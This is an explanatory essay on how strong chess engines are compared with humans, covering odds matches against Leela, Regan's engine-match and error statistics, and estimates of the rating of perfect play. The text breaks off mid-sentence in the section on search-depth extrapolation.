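Amateurs have run "brains beat brawn" experiments to test whether a large material advantage lets an ordinary player beat a standard engine. In *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, a player who gives their own rating as 1300 reports consistently beating a modern version of Stockfish at queen odds, where the engine starts without its queen. The player expected to lose to Carlsen at the same odds, and suspected that an engine trained to play from behind would also win easily.

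The results of the Leela bots support that suspicion. According to Leela Chess Zero, by December 2025 a human needed to be near international master level, around 2400, to break even in blitz against the bot that gives queen odds. The amateur's games and these blitz games are not strictly comparable, but a difference of about a thousand points is too large for time limits alone to explain.

An unmodified engine is at a disadvantage in such experiments because its developers tune it for games that start level. Stockfish would never lose its queen for nothing in the opening, so a game that begins without one is far from anything it normally plays, while the human can play ordinary chess with an extra piece. The engine's search does constantly reach lopsided positions and has to evaluate them well enough to reject them, but the engine has not been tuned to recover when behind. Beating standard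 Stockfish at queen odds is therefore weak evidence of how a strong opponent could use the remaining pieces.

A cleaner way to measure the value of material would be to have Stockfish play both sides and find how much extra thinking time makes up for a missing piece. That would remove human error from the comparison, but it would not measure how often people err.

### Slow games and distance from perfect play

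The size of the handicap Leela can give depends largely on the time control. At rook odds its performance rating was 2909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, a difference of nearly 600 points. Twelve of the 17 players who took rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, so the 2321 figure may be somewhat low. Leela itself played at blitz speed, on up to 12 boards at once.

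From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a slow match against Leela would be even for a human rated about 2400 at rook odds, or about 2600 at knight odds. On that estimate, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 0.84 points per game with an extra knight, so he would need a handicap smaller than a knight for an even slow match.

The estimate for knight odds rests on few games. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played an eight-game match against the bot in January 2025 at 60 minutes plus 30 seconds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that he won. Leela was competitive without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight. In Jerusalem the top-rated player, an international master, lost his only game at knight odds.

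A large handicap shows a large practical gap between humans and engines, but it does not measure how far either is from perfect play. The bot improved greatly between the matches with Navara and Liang because its developers trained it for odds games, which did not require it to play better from the normal starting position. A future bot could give larger odds by exploiting human mistakes better, without coming closer to perfect play.

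Still, the handicap results are evidence that top grandmasters are not near the limit in blitz. A player who never errs would win every game from a winning position, however small the advantage. Grandmasters near that limit would win almost every game with an extra rook, and they do not. The evidence is weaker for slow games from the normal starting position, where a human needs only to hold a draw. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela generally allowed a repetition while it was still far behind. An engine that starts level does not have that reason to accept a draw.

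## How often top players choose the engine's first move, and what the figure measures

A grandmaster who needs an extra knight to play Leela on even terms still chooses an engine's first move most of the time. The match rate rises slowly with playing strength, and engines often disagree with each other, which helps explain how both facts can be true.

### Match rates by rating

In his University at Buffalo notes, Kenneth Regan groups players by rating and computes how often each group plays the engine's first choice. The engine, Stockfish 16, searches every position to a depth of at least 20 and examines at least 5 million positions in the process. At the September 2024 Chess Olympiad, a team event for national sides of all levels, the top group had an average rating of 2770 and matched Stockfish's first choice on 65 per cent of counted moves.

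The match rates of the other groups at that Olympiad lie close to a straight line. When Regan left out the top group, the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between groups. Scaled error also falls almost in a straight line as ratings rise, and Regan gives the formula:

scaled error in pawns = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × rating

The slope of the match-rate line can be estimated from two points. One is the 65 per cent at 2770. The other is the rating at which Regan's lines would reach 100 per cent, which his later University at Buffalo notes put somewhere above 5000. Between those points the match rate rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points, which gives these figures:

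| Rating | Match rate | Scaled error (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 53% (estimate) | 13.2 |
| 2400 | about 59% (estimate) | 8.8 |
| 2700 | about 64% (estimate) | 5.4 |
| 2770 | 65% (measured) | 4.6 |

The three estimated rates could be wrong by several points, since the top group is not exactly on the line. The slope is probably about right, because an older model with a different engine gives a similar slope. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, projected how often players rated about 2500 and players rated about 3050 would match the engine Rybka 3 on the same positions. In three sets of games, the projected rate for the stronger players was 9 to 10.5 percentage points higher, or 1.6 to 1.9 points per 100 rating points.

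In earlier data, from the five Olympiads between 2010 and 2018, the match rate plotted against rating curved at the low end, and Regan got a convincing straight line only after dropping players below 1700 and a top group averaging 2820. He now thinks the problem was mainly with the ratings. Another measure, which accepts any of the engine's top three moves that loses no more than half a pawn, had a kink near 2000. The FIDE statistician Jeff Sonas had separately concluded that ratings below 2000 were too low. In March 2024 FIDE raised them by compressing the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000, and in the second half of that year the match rate followed a straight line with no groups left out.

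Data from individual tournaments in January 2025 also fit a line, though less tightly. After Regan removed groups with fewer than 1,000 moves, the line accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. He concludes that match rate and scaled error should be linear in rating across the whole range of human skill. He trusts the measurements only up to a strength of about 3100, because the reference engine is not much stronger than that at these settings.

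Regan analyzed online blitz games from Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com tournament, played from October 2024 to early February 2025. Apart from the smallest groups, match rates again rose in a straight line with the players' Chess.com ratings and with their FIDE ratings for slow chess. Match rates were lower in blitz, however. Regan estimates that the short time limit reduces the quality of play by more than 600 rating points, which at the slope above would lower a player's match rate by roughly 10 percentage points.

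### What a percentage point is worth

A player who improves by 100 rating points gains 1.6 percentage points in agreement with the engine, which is about 0.6 of a move in a game with 40 counted moves. A gap of 400 points, enough for the stronger player to average 0.91 points per game, corresponds to finding the engine's first choice about two and a half more times per game. Two players can therefore both agree with the engine often and still differ greatly in strength. On most moves the weaker player does as well as the stronger one, and the few moves where they differ decide the result.

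It also means that the match rate measures individual players imprecisely. If a player's true rate is 65 per cent, the rate in a 40-move sample will usually fall between 50 and 80 per cent by chance alone. Over the roughly 3,000 counted moves that a top player makes in a year, the margin shrinks to less than 2 percentage points either way, which still corresponds to about 100 rating points.

Measures of error separate players more clearly than match rates do. A matching move loses nothing, so all the average error comes from moves that don't match. By the figures in the table, a player rated 2770 misses the engine's first choice on 35 per cent of moves and loses an average of 13 centipawns per miss, after scaling. A player rated 2000 misses on about 47 per cent and loses about 28 centipawns each time. From 2000 to 2770, the number of misses falls by about a quarter, while the average loss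 per miss falls by about half.

The largest collection of analyzed moves is Ismail's, with about 1.57 billion: 1.34 billion by ordinary Lichess users, 226 million by engines, and 1.26 million from games involving the top 20 grandmasters in history. He measured the expected points players missed per game rather than how often they chose the engine's move. The Lichess users averaged 1.97, three times Carlsen's figure of 0.66 in elite events. Some of that difference comes from time limits, because the Lichess sample includes blitz and the elite games were slow.

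Changing the engine has a limited effect on the broad pattern of errors. Regan, Biswas and Zhou analyzed 726,120 positions from tournaments in 2010 to 2012 with four engines (Komodo 6, Stockfish DD, Houdini 4 and Rybka 3), each set to a strength of around 2700. With all four, players' errors were larger the further the position was from level, and they grew faster for the side that was behind. But Stockfish's evaluations were about 1.5 times as large as those of most other engines. The comparison covered only average error, so it does not show that the four engines would have given the same match rates.

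### What 100 per cent would mean

A match rate of 100 per cent would mean that a player had always chosen the same move as one engine at one search setting, not that the player had played perfectly. Even major engines agree on the best move only about 75 per cent of the time at the depths Regan uses, according to the University at Buffalo notes.

Disagreement at this level can occur without any mistakes. Suppose half of all positions have one best move, and the other half have two equally good ones. Two perfect players who choose at random between equal moves would agree on all of the first half and about half of the second, or 75 per cent of positions. With three equal moves, they would agree on about 67 per cent.

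The grandmasters at the Olympiad look much closer to the engines when their match rate is compared with 75 per cent, the rate at which two engines agree. In 40 counted moves, two engines disagree on about 10, while a player with a 65 per cent match rate differs from the engine on 14, only about four more per game. This supports the view that top players are near the limit, but it doesn't settle it, because one of those four moves could lose the game. The difference is also only a rough estimate, because the engines' disagreements come from a different set of positions.

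A cheater who copied the reference engine could easily exceed 75 per cent, so the figure is not a ceiling. A player much stronger than the engine might fall below it, because some of the player's apparent errors would be the engine's mistakes.

For example, Ismail calculated that Stockfish missed an average of −0.14 points per game in games between engines. He could not use a stronger program as a judge, so he used the evaluations of each engine's opponent just before and just after the engine's moves. The figure is negative because Stockfish's opponents had underestimated its moves, so their assessments of their own chances tended to get worse after it moved.

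### AlphaZero, Komodo and the losing engine

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is the clearest example of a stronger player with a lower match rate. In 2017 it beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected to the conditions because Stockfish had a fixed minute per move, no opening book and too little memory for its 64 processor threads. DeepMind initially released ten games, which it selected from AlphaZero's wins.

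In a comment on *Truth From Zero?*, Regan reported the results of running two reference engines over these ten games, each on a single processor core for five to seven hours per game. Komodo 11.2 searched to a depth of at least 25 and Stockfish 8 to at least 27, and both examined at least 100 million positions per move.

| Reference engine | Player | Matching moves | Average error (pawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
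| Komodo 11.2 | AlphaZero | 294 of 494 (59.5%) | 0.019 |
| Komodo 11.2 | Stockfish 8 | 339 of 495 (68.5%) | 0.027 |
| Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero | 265 of 463 (57.2%) | 0.023 |
| Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 8 (64 threads) | 331 of 459 (72.1%) | 0.024 |

Komodo's first choice matched Stockfish's move more often than AlphaZero's, even though AlphaZero won and made smaller errors by Komodo's evaluations. The most likely explanation is that Komodo and Stockfish were similar programs. Both searched in the traditional way, whereas AlphaZero combined a neural network with a different kind of search. Similar engines tend to rank good moves similarly, and an engine of another design can choose different moves that are no worse.

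The last row shows that Stockfish 8 chose the same move on one core as on 64 threads only 72 per cent of the time.

The gap of 9 percentage points in agreement with Komodo is too large to be plausibly due to chance over nearly 500 moves each. The differences in average error are less reliable because they almost vanish when Stockfish is the reference. Regan also suggested that AlphaZero's errors might be smaller just because it won all ten games. He considered ten games far too few to draw conclusions about strength, even without the problem of how DeepMind had selected them.

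These rates cannot be compared directly with the human ones, because the engines, depths and positions were all different. A direct comparison would rank AlphaZero, at 59.5 per cent, below the grandmasters who scored 65 per cent in Budapest.

### Why strong players choose other moves

Some of the misses are ties for best, which Regan says are common. The order in which an engine lists tied moves is not pure chance, however. Regan describes which one comes first as "still highly significant", so counting every tied move as a match would lose information.

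Forced moves push the rate the other way. If an opponent captures a queen and only one move recaptures it, almost everyone will play that move, and it counts as much as a brilliant one. Regan and colleagues call a position forcing if only one move avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. They used the same model as before to estimate how much this matters, by asking how often a player of fixed skill would match the engine in different sets of games:

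| Games | Projected match rate at 2500 | Projected match rate at 3050 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of people with engines, 2007–08 | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| Engines, 2007–08 | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| Engines, 2013 | 48.0% | 57.1% |

At a skill of 3050, the projected rate of choosing the engine's first move varies by 8 percentage points depending only on the positions, about as much as it would with a change of 450 rating points. A player rated 2500 would match the engine almost as often in positions from the teams' games as a player rated 3050 would in positions from the 2013 engine games.

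This affects comparisons between people and machines because people tend to make games more forcing. In the teams' tournaments, where people could consult any number of engines but made the final choice of each move, positions had fewer reasonable options than in games between engines alone. A high human match rate therefore partly reflects the kind of game people choose to play. The University at Buffalo notes compare it with a cricketer's batting figures, which look better if the home pitch is easy.

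Opening preparation also inflates the rate, because it often runs well past the eight turns that Regan excludes. Suppose a player remembers the first 20 moves of a 40-move game. Of the 32 counted moves, 12 come from memory and 20 from thinking at the board. If the player matches the engine on 90 per cent of the remembered moves and 50 per cent of the others, the overall rate is 65 per cent. In this invented example, the overall rate is 15 percentage points higher than the rate for moves the player found unaided.

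Finally, strong players sometimes reject the engine's first choice on purpose. Ismail points out that elite players know the engines' top moves in common openings and these moves often lead to draws. A player who needs to win may prefer a slightly inferior move that the opponent has not studied. In title matches, Carlsen missed about as many points per game as Anand but scored slightly higher on Ismail's combined measure of results and accuracy. Ismail takes this as a sign that Carlsen's moves led his opponents to make more errors.

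Results from teams of people and engines offer some support for departing from the engine's first choice. Regan and colleagues report that the best teams looked for moves that fitted their own plans rather than blindly playing any engine's top recommendation. The teams' moves had an estimated rating of 3106, compared with 2985 for leading engines of the same period playing alone. The gap fell to 56 points and became less certain when the researchers excluded everything beyond move 60, where the engines had played many more moves than the teams. By 2013, engines had closed most of the gap.

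### Two games of forty moves

Suppose that two players each make 40 counted moves from a drawn position. Player A matches the engine 38 times and makes two blunders, each of which turns a draw into a loss. The opponent gives the draw back after the first but not after the second. Player B matches the engine 24 times, and the other 16 moves are equally good alternatives. If each of A's blunders costs three pawns, the measures come out like this:

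| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 95% | 60% |
| Average centipawn loss | 15 | 0 |
| Missed points | 1.0 | 0 |
| Moves that kept the game value | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Result | Loss | Draw |

B played perfectly and A lost, although A's match rate is 35 percentage points higher. Real players rarely differ this much, and over thousands of moves match rate and quality of play rise together. But the example shows why the match rate can't distinguish a nearly perfect player from one who regularly gives up half a point.

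When even elite players depart from the engine's first choice, some of their moves are harmless alternatives and others are mistakes. Regan and colleagues compared positions with the same evaluation, some with the favoured player to move and others with the opponent to move. People scored 2 to 3 percentage points less when it was their own turn, apparently because they had the first chance to blunder. The effect appeared among players rated above 2700 as well as those below 2300, but not in games between engines, which rarely blunder.

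### When departing from an engine does no harm

Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior*, tested whether people play worse when they depart from the choices of an engine of roughly their own strength. They used 106,391 moves from 1,982 slow games played from 2014 to 2017 by professionals rated between 2500 and 2881. They left out each player's first fifteen moves to reduce the influence of preparation.

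The economists used Stockfish 8 at two strengths. At a depth of 12, it played at about the level of a 2700-rated grandmaster and chose a move in every position. They measured that move and the human's against the engine's choice at a depth of 21, where it had an estimated rating of 3150. They then compared how much each move lost relative to that choice.

On about 60 per cent of moves, the human and the weaker engine did equally well. The human did better on 17.5 per cent and worse on 22.3 per cent, so when their moves differed in quality, the human's was better 44 per cent of the time. Two different moves count as equal if the judge gives them the same value, so the 60 per cent is not the rate at which the human chose the engine's move.

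This balance results partly from the study's design. The economists set the weaker engine's strength to resemble that of the players, whose average rating was just under 2680, so neither side could have come out far ahead. The study's new finding is that two players of similar strength reach this balance with different moves. A grandmaster who departs from a 2700-strength engine's choice is only slightly more likely to lose by it than to gain. A departure from the 3150-strength judge's choice could at best equal it, since the method treats that choice as the best move.

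Compared with level positions, players who were more than half a pawn ahead were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose a worse move than the weaker engine. Players who were more than half a pawn behind chose better moves than the engine more often and worse ones less often. An extra hour on the clock raised the share of better moves by about 4 percentage points and cut the share of worse ones by 2.5. Both better and worse moves were more common in positions that took the engine longer to analyze.

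Players tended to play worse moves when they thought longer. Each additional minute of thought was associated with an increase of 0.9 percentage points in the share of moves that were better than the engine's, and 1.3 points in the share that were worse. According to the paper's abstract, players departed from the engine's move more often when they decided faster, but its regression tables show the opposite. In both, faster decisions went with better play. This does not show that thinking longer causes worse moves, because players spend more time on harder positions, and the study's measure of complexity may not capture all of that difficulty.

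All of these results rely on an engine's judgment of move quality. Zegners and colleagues did not measure whether moves the engine rated slightly below its first choice scored more points because opponents replied badly.

### Positions that are level only for the engine

Evidence on practical results comes from online games that pass through positions an engine considers equal. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, collected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 placed within 10 centipawns of zero at depth 28. They came up about 16 million times in a half-sample of Lichess games from October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's actual results with what the players' ratings predicted. The difference, which he calls the skew, would be close to zero in every position if these positions were as equal for people as they are for the engine.

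To test whether the skews were more than noise, Park randomly split the accounts into two groups that never shared a game. He then used the skew in one group to predict the skew in the other, comparing positions only within the same opening family. The slope was 0.69, or about 1.05 after correction for measurement error; a slope of one would mean that the skew carried over in full. The pattern also held in games from June 2026, including games between accounts absent from the October sample.

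Most of the skews were small, with a median of about 2 percentage points of White's score in either direction. In 71 positions the skew was at least 5 percentage points in both groups, which is the effect of a rating gap of about 50 points. Some of these positions were sharp gambits and others were quiet setups. The engine's evaluations fell within a narrow band, and differences between them explained only about 2 per cent of the variation between positions of the same family.

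A match rate doesn't reflect how well people score in the positions that a move leads to. Suppose an engine evaluates its first and second choices at 0.00, and the second leads to a position in which people score 5 percentage points better than their ratings predict. A player who chooses the second move gives up nothing according to the engine and can expect a better score against a human opponent, but the move still counts as a miss.

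The result may not apply directly to grandmasters. About three quarters of the occurrences came from blitz, and slow games were too rare to give a useful estimate. The skews were nearly as large among players above 1800 as among those below 1500, but the study has no separate figures for elite players. It has also not been peer reviewed.

The study also does not establish that the positions themselves cause the skew. The disadvantaged side thought longer, and in the 71 most skewed positions its average thinking time was 67 per cent higher than the other side's. This could mean that it faced harder problems. But the favoured side moved faster than players in comparable balanced positions, which would be expected if it was following moves prepared before the game. Park cannot separate the two explanations without assigning players to positions at random, which he plans to do in a follow-up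 study.

### Human error where the answer is known

All of the measures so far rely on an engine's judgment, but endgame tablebases make that unnecessary. In the 40-move example, scoring by tablebase would show no errors by Player B and exactly two by Player A. Choosing the second of two equal moves would not count as an error.

Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used tablebases in this way in 2016 to study human error. They examined how a player's skill, the time available and the inherent difficulty of the position affected whether the player would blunder. According to Park's summary, difficulty was the dominant influence.

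The difficulty of a position can affect a player's error rate more than skill does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a master errs in 1 per cent of easy positions and 20 per cent of hard ones, and a club player in 2 per cent and 30 per cent. At either level of difficulty, the club player errs at most twice as often as the master, but both err at least 15 times as often in hard positions as in easy ones. If the club player faced only easy positions and the master only hard ones, the master would err ten times as often.

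The number of correct moves in a position only partly indicates how hard it is to play. A single saving move may be trivial to find if it is an obvious recapture, or nearly impossible if it is a quiet king move whose purpose becomes clear much later. Every alternative loses in both cases, but only the obvious recapture reliably raises a player's match rate.

Tablebases cover only endgames, so error rates measured with them do not carry over to a crowded middlegame. They do show how difficult chess can be even with very few pieces. In some seven-piece positions, the win takes more than 500 moves. Regan notes in *Truth From Zero?* that no person would find many of these moves, and neither would any engine of the time without the tables.

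## What rating perfect play would have

Complete tablebases stop at seven pieces, so nobody can measure how strong perfect play would be over a whole game. Any rating for it must come from extending a trend in weaker play, or from an assumption about how many points a weaker player would score against it. The estimates run from about 3200 to nearly 7000. Some use the human rating scale and others use those of engine lists, so a difference of a few hundred rating points may only reflect the different scales, while larger differences come from the assumptions.

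### Extending the error line to zero

The lower estimates come mostly from Kenneth Regan's regressions. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), he fitted his model of move choice to games from 2006 to 2009, separately for players at each rating level. He then used each model to project the average scaled error on one fixed set of positions from world championship events. Because the positions were the same for every level, differences in difficulty could not affect the comparison.

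| Rating | Projected error (pawns) | Rating from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.0572 | 2689 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 | 2609 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 | 2509 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 | 2417 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 | 2272 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 | 2210 |

The line is:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × error

For the 2700 group, an error of 0.0572 gives a rating of 3571 − (15,413 × 0.0572), or about 2689. With no error, the rating would be 3571. Regan concluded that perfect play has a rating under 3600, at least as judged by the engine Rybka 3 at depth 13.

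The line comes within 30 points of every group, but the groups span only 500 points and the line has to extend another 871 to reach zero error, so small changes in the fit change the estimate. A line through only the 2700 and 2200 groups reaches zero error at about 3620, and a line through only the 2700 and 2500 groups reaches it at about 3680.

Regan got similar figures with other engines. In *KWR's Screening Tests with Houdini 3*, his rough rule for turning error into a rating starts from 3550. In *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a magazine profile, he said his model put perfect play at 3600, when engines were rated 3200 to 3300. These figures agree well, but they do not confirm one another, because they all assume that the straight line continues far beyond the players it was fitted to.

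In *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan showed how much the estimated rating of perfect play depends on how he measures error. He used Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7 to judge nearly 3 million positions from 36 rating levels. With raw centipawn loss, the rating at which error would reach zero was 3200 or below for both engines. With scaled error, it rose to nearly 3400. The CCRL list rated the same two engines at 3337 and 3354, so the raw measure would make them stronger than perfect play.

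The raw line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation between levels, and the scaled line did slightly better. Regan pointed out that he could have stopped at the raw version and announced, from a very large data set, that perfect play would be rated 3200. The close fit shows that the line describes human players well, but not that it stays straight for players hundreds of points stronger than any human.

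Readers of *When Data Serves Turkey* suggested several explanations for the difference between the two figures. One was random noise, which flattens a fitted line and so lowers the rating at which it reaches zero error. But the line explains 99 per cent of the variation, so noise can have lowered that rating by only about a dozen points, not 200. Another reader suggested that the engine wrongly counts as errors some moves that strong players choose for their better practical chances. Scaling would remove part of this effect, and a better correction would raise the estimate further. He proposed refitting the line using only balanced positions, where the effect should be smallest.

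A more basic objection is that zero measured error may not mean perfect play. A copy of the reference engine at the same settings would make the same choices and have no measured error, however weak it was. One reader therefore argued that the line leads to the engine's rating, not that of perfect play. Regan replied that it estimates perfect play as judged by that engine, and that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the estimate. If the estimate simply followed the engine's strength, it should have risen, so the objection can't be the whole explanation. But a better engine shouldn't lower the rating of perfect play either.

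### Capping the rating with draws

Regan also gave an argument that needs no trend line. Suppose that a player rated 2800, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against the strongest possible opponent and lost the rest. The player's expected score would be 0.01. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating gap for an expected score s:

gap = 400 × log10((1 − s) / s)

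For a score of 0.01, the gap is 798 points. The strongest possible opponent could then be rated no higher than 3598.

The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows whether a grandmaster would draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent. A draw rate of one in 500 would put the limit at about 4000, and one in 5,000 would put it at about 4400. If the CCRL blitz ratings carry over to the human scale, Carlsen at his peak could expect about one draw in 95 games against Stockfish, so one in fifty is optimistic even against existing engines.

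By 2017 Regan had replaced the grandmaster with an engine. In *Truth From Zero?*, he postulated that a slightly randomized version of a top program would score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any strategy. The engine might choose at random between two moves of equal value, but it would always play a move that was a fifth of a pawn better than the rest. Without randomness, an opponent who knew the program exactly could work out a winning line in advance and play it every time.

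Regan started from the ratings used for the TCEC engine championship, which had Stockfish at 3226. The table shows the limits that follow from different results for Stockfish:

| Stockfish's result | Score | Rating gap | Highest possible rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 draws in 20 games | 5% | 512 | 3738 |
| 3 draws in 20 games | 7.5% | 436 | 3662 |
| 2 points in 20 games | 10% | 382 | 3608 |
| 3 points in 20 games | 15% | 301 | 3527 |

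The assumed score of 10 to 15 per cent does give Regan's range of 3500 to 3600. But he is mistaken in writing that 2 or 3 draws in every 20 games would hold the stronger player to this range. A draw is worth half a point, so Stockfish would need 4 to 6 draws in 20 games. With only 2 or 3, the limit would be between about 3660 and 3740.

The choice of rating list makes a similar difference. CCRL rated its leading engines above 3400 at the time. If an engine rated 3400 would score 10 to 15 per cent against perfect play, perfect play would be rated about 3700 to 3780.

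One advantage of the postulate is that better engines could refute it. Regan wrote in a comment that a program would refute it by scoring over 90 per cent against a randomized Stockfish 8 running on perhaps four processors. AlphaZero scored only 64 per cent, even though critics thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish.

In his 2025 notes for the University at Buffalo, Regan raised the minimum score to 25 per cent, the standard he calls "top-class". To meet that standard, an engine that never won would have to draw half its games, even against an opponent designed to beat it. Regan considers it plausible that the best current engines do so on ordinary hardware, with two hours per side plus 30 seconds per move and a little randomization.

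A score of 25 per cent corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points, which Regan rounds to 200. He infers that no player could be rated above the 3800s, and suggests 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. The estimate also depends on the rating list. Adding 191 points to the 2026 ratings given earlier produces 3803 from CEGT's rating of Stockfish 18, and 3983 from CCRL's blitz rating of Stockfish 17.1.

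The rating of perfect play should not have changed between 2017 and 2025. As engines improve, the best engine's rating and its score against a perfect opponent should both rise, and these changes should cancel out in the estimate. But Regan's estimate rose by more than 200 points. This could be because the rating scales differ, one of the assumed minimum scores is wrong, or both.

### Whether a top engine could hold the draw

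Contributors to the forum thread *Perfect chess engine elo* (2020) debated a similar claim, that perfect play from the starting position would be rated within 200 points of Stockfish under TCEC's long time limits. Several objected that Stockfish misses the key move in some positions. Alayan Feh, who himself thought the claim too optimistic, replied that this was irrelevant because an engine can avoid losing from the starting position without playing every legal position correctly, since it will never reach most of them.

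Feh also cited a test on 10 million random seven-piece positions. An older version of Stockfish, with tablebases for six pieces, got 99.999 per cent of them right after searching a few billion positions for each one. At that rate, an engine would play 40 moves without an error in 99.96 per cent of games. Another contributor answered that the losing mistake would most likely come early in the game, and the endgame would only show its consequences. This is a serious weakness in the test. An opponent looking for mistakes would also not aim for random endgame positions.

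Another contributor posted a game that Stockfish 12 had lost to the engine Dragon. It was a two-minute game on a laptop processor, so it is weak evidence about play at long time limits.

The low estimates also depend on chess being a draw. Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero?*, considered what would happen if chess were a forced win for White, with only one winning move at each turn. A perfect opponent would then win every game with White. To score 25 per cent overall, Stockfish would have to win half of its games with White, playing every move of those games perfectly. Gerdes thought this very unlikely, since engines still often disagree about the best move. If chess is a draw and most positions allow several drawing moves, 25 per cent is much easier to reach.

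### Four lines with different limits

Regan's 2025 notes for the University at Buffalo extend several of his measures to the point where they can't improve any further. If all of them measured closeness to perfect play, they should arrive at about the same rating, but they do not:

| Measure | Limit | Rating at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 100% | above 5000 |
| Match rate | 75% (agreement between engines) | 3500 to 4000 |
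| Scaled error, slow games, July–December 2024 | zero | 3193 |
| Scaled error, slow games, January 2025, curved fit | zero | about 3500 |
| Error in online blitz | zero | above 4600 (Chess.com scale) |

The figure above 5000 is the easiest to dismiss, since even major engines match each other on only about 75 per cent of moves. Regan considers the rating for 75 per cent agreement more plausible, and it falls within his preferred range.

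However, that figure depends on the assumptions behind it. The top Olympiad group had a match rate of 65 per cent at a rating of 2770. If the rate rises by 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points from there, it reaches 75 per cent at about 3400, below Regan's range. If engines agreed with each other on 70 per cent of moves instead of 75, the result would be about 3100. In comments on *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan reported engine agreement in the 70s on positions from human games and sometimes below 70 per cent on positions from engine games. The 75 per cent rate is also for two imperfect engines, and perfect players could agree with an engine more or less often.

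The error lines for slow games have the opposite problem, because they put perfect play below the ratings of existing engines. The 3193 figure is close to the result of the Olympiad formula given earlier, in which scaled error reaches zero at 0.3549 / 0.0001114, or 3186. In the January 2025 data, a straight line also ended below Regan's range, and only a curve reached the bottom of that range. A curve with one more adjustable term can end at a very different rating while fitting human players about equally well.

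The blitz figure of 4600 needs two corrections to be comparable with the others. Regan estimates that blitz lowers the quality of play by more than 600 rating points, and that Chess.com ratings are at least 200 points higher than FIDE's. Subtracting 800 points gives about 3800, which is within his range but still about 600 points above the linear estimate for slow games.

Regan thinks the limits of his engine analysis may explain all of these discrepancies. He runs the engine quickly to process large numbers of games, and at those settings it has a rating of about 3100 to 3200. He bases this partly on matches in which it scored over 75 per cent against a limited version of the engine Toga II. Toga II's programmer had estimated that version's rating at about 2900, so the score would put Regan's engine at 3100 or slightly higher.

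Regan therefore says that estimates above 3100 need support from other evidence. That includes every estimate of perfect play in the table, as well as the 2012 figure of 3571, which came from an older engine and a shallower search. His data are still good enough for detecting cheats, because the best humans are well below 3100 and engines are well above it.

### Extrapolating from draws between equals

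The stronger two evenly matched players are, the more often they draw. In *Perfect play*, on an engine forum, elpapa suggested plotting the draw rate against rating and extending the curve to 100 per cent. If chess is a draw, two perfect players would always draw, so the curve should reach 100 per cent at the rating of perfect play.

Estimates of the rating of perfect play vary widely. A contributor to *Perfect play* used games between CCRL engines rated within 20 points of each other, and a straight line through the data reached 100 per cent at about 4400. *God's Chess Rating* (Rutman, 2021) combined games between people with games between engines and got 5237. A reader who commented on *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) had estimated about 3800 around 2010, from the way draws increased with ratings and thinking time, but now thinks 3700 might be a little more accurate.

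The shape of the curve is one reason for the disagreement. A parabola fitted the forum data better than a straight line, but the engine tester Kai Laskos preferred the line. He suspected that many of the strongest engines drew with each other more often because they were related. Another contributor recommended leaving out all games between versions of the same engine. Rutman expected the draw rate to level off as it approached 100 per cent, which would put perfect play higher than his line does. He therefore gave 5237 as a rough lower bound and warned that the true figure might be far from it.

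Draw rates also vary with the conditions. One contributor to elpapa's thread pointed out that engines in the TCEC final, playing at a strength of around 3500, already drew 90 per cent of their games, even from unbalanced openings. On the straight line, a 90 per cent draw rate corresponds to a much higher rating. Testing the same engines with longer thinking times and different openings would therefore change the estimated rating of perfect play.

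Even a reliable draw rate of 100 per cent would not prove that the players were perfect. H. G. Muller, a moderator on the forum that hosted the discussion, observed that it would show only that neither player's errors were large enough to lose to the other. Two equal engines might each make small errors in every game without ever reaching a lost position, while a stronger opponent could still beat both. If so, perfect play lies above the rating at which the line reaches 100 per cent.

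Draws can also lower the maximum possible rating. The essay *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) argues that ratings get closer together as decisive games become rare. In its example, a perfect player beats an almost perfect one 12 times, never loses, and draws the other 123,765 games. The Elo formula would put them only about 0.03 rating points apart.

If perfect play were rated 1,600 points above a current engine, the engine would score only about one draw in 5,000 games against it. That gap equals eight steps of 200 points, with the player on each step winning at least 52 of every 100 games against the player one step below. This is possible even if equal players always draw, but it requires that engines which hardly ever lose to their equals still make many errors that a stronger player could punish.

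Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, puts the maximum rating at about 4000. He reasons that chess is a draw and that a player who calculates deeply enough can always get at least a draw from the starting position. He estimates that at around 4000, a player could no longer beat an opponent of similar strength. His argument is a good reason to expect a limit, but he does not derive 4000 from any data. The chart in his article levels off at 4000 because he told ChatGPT to draw it that way.

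### Extrapolating from search depth

Engines play better when they search deeper, so another way to estimate the rating of perfect play is to extrapolate the gain per half-move until the search covers an entire game. In a 2013 experiment, the engine Houdini 1.5a played 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20 half-moves. An analysis of grandmasters' play in that year's Candidates Tournament placed the engine at about 2894 on the human scale when it searched to depth 20. Near that depth, each extra half-move added about 66.3 rating points.

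If a typical game lasts 80 half-moves, a search to the end needs 60 more than depth 20:

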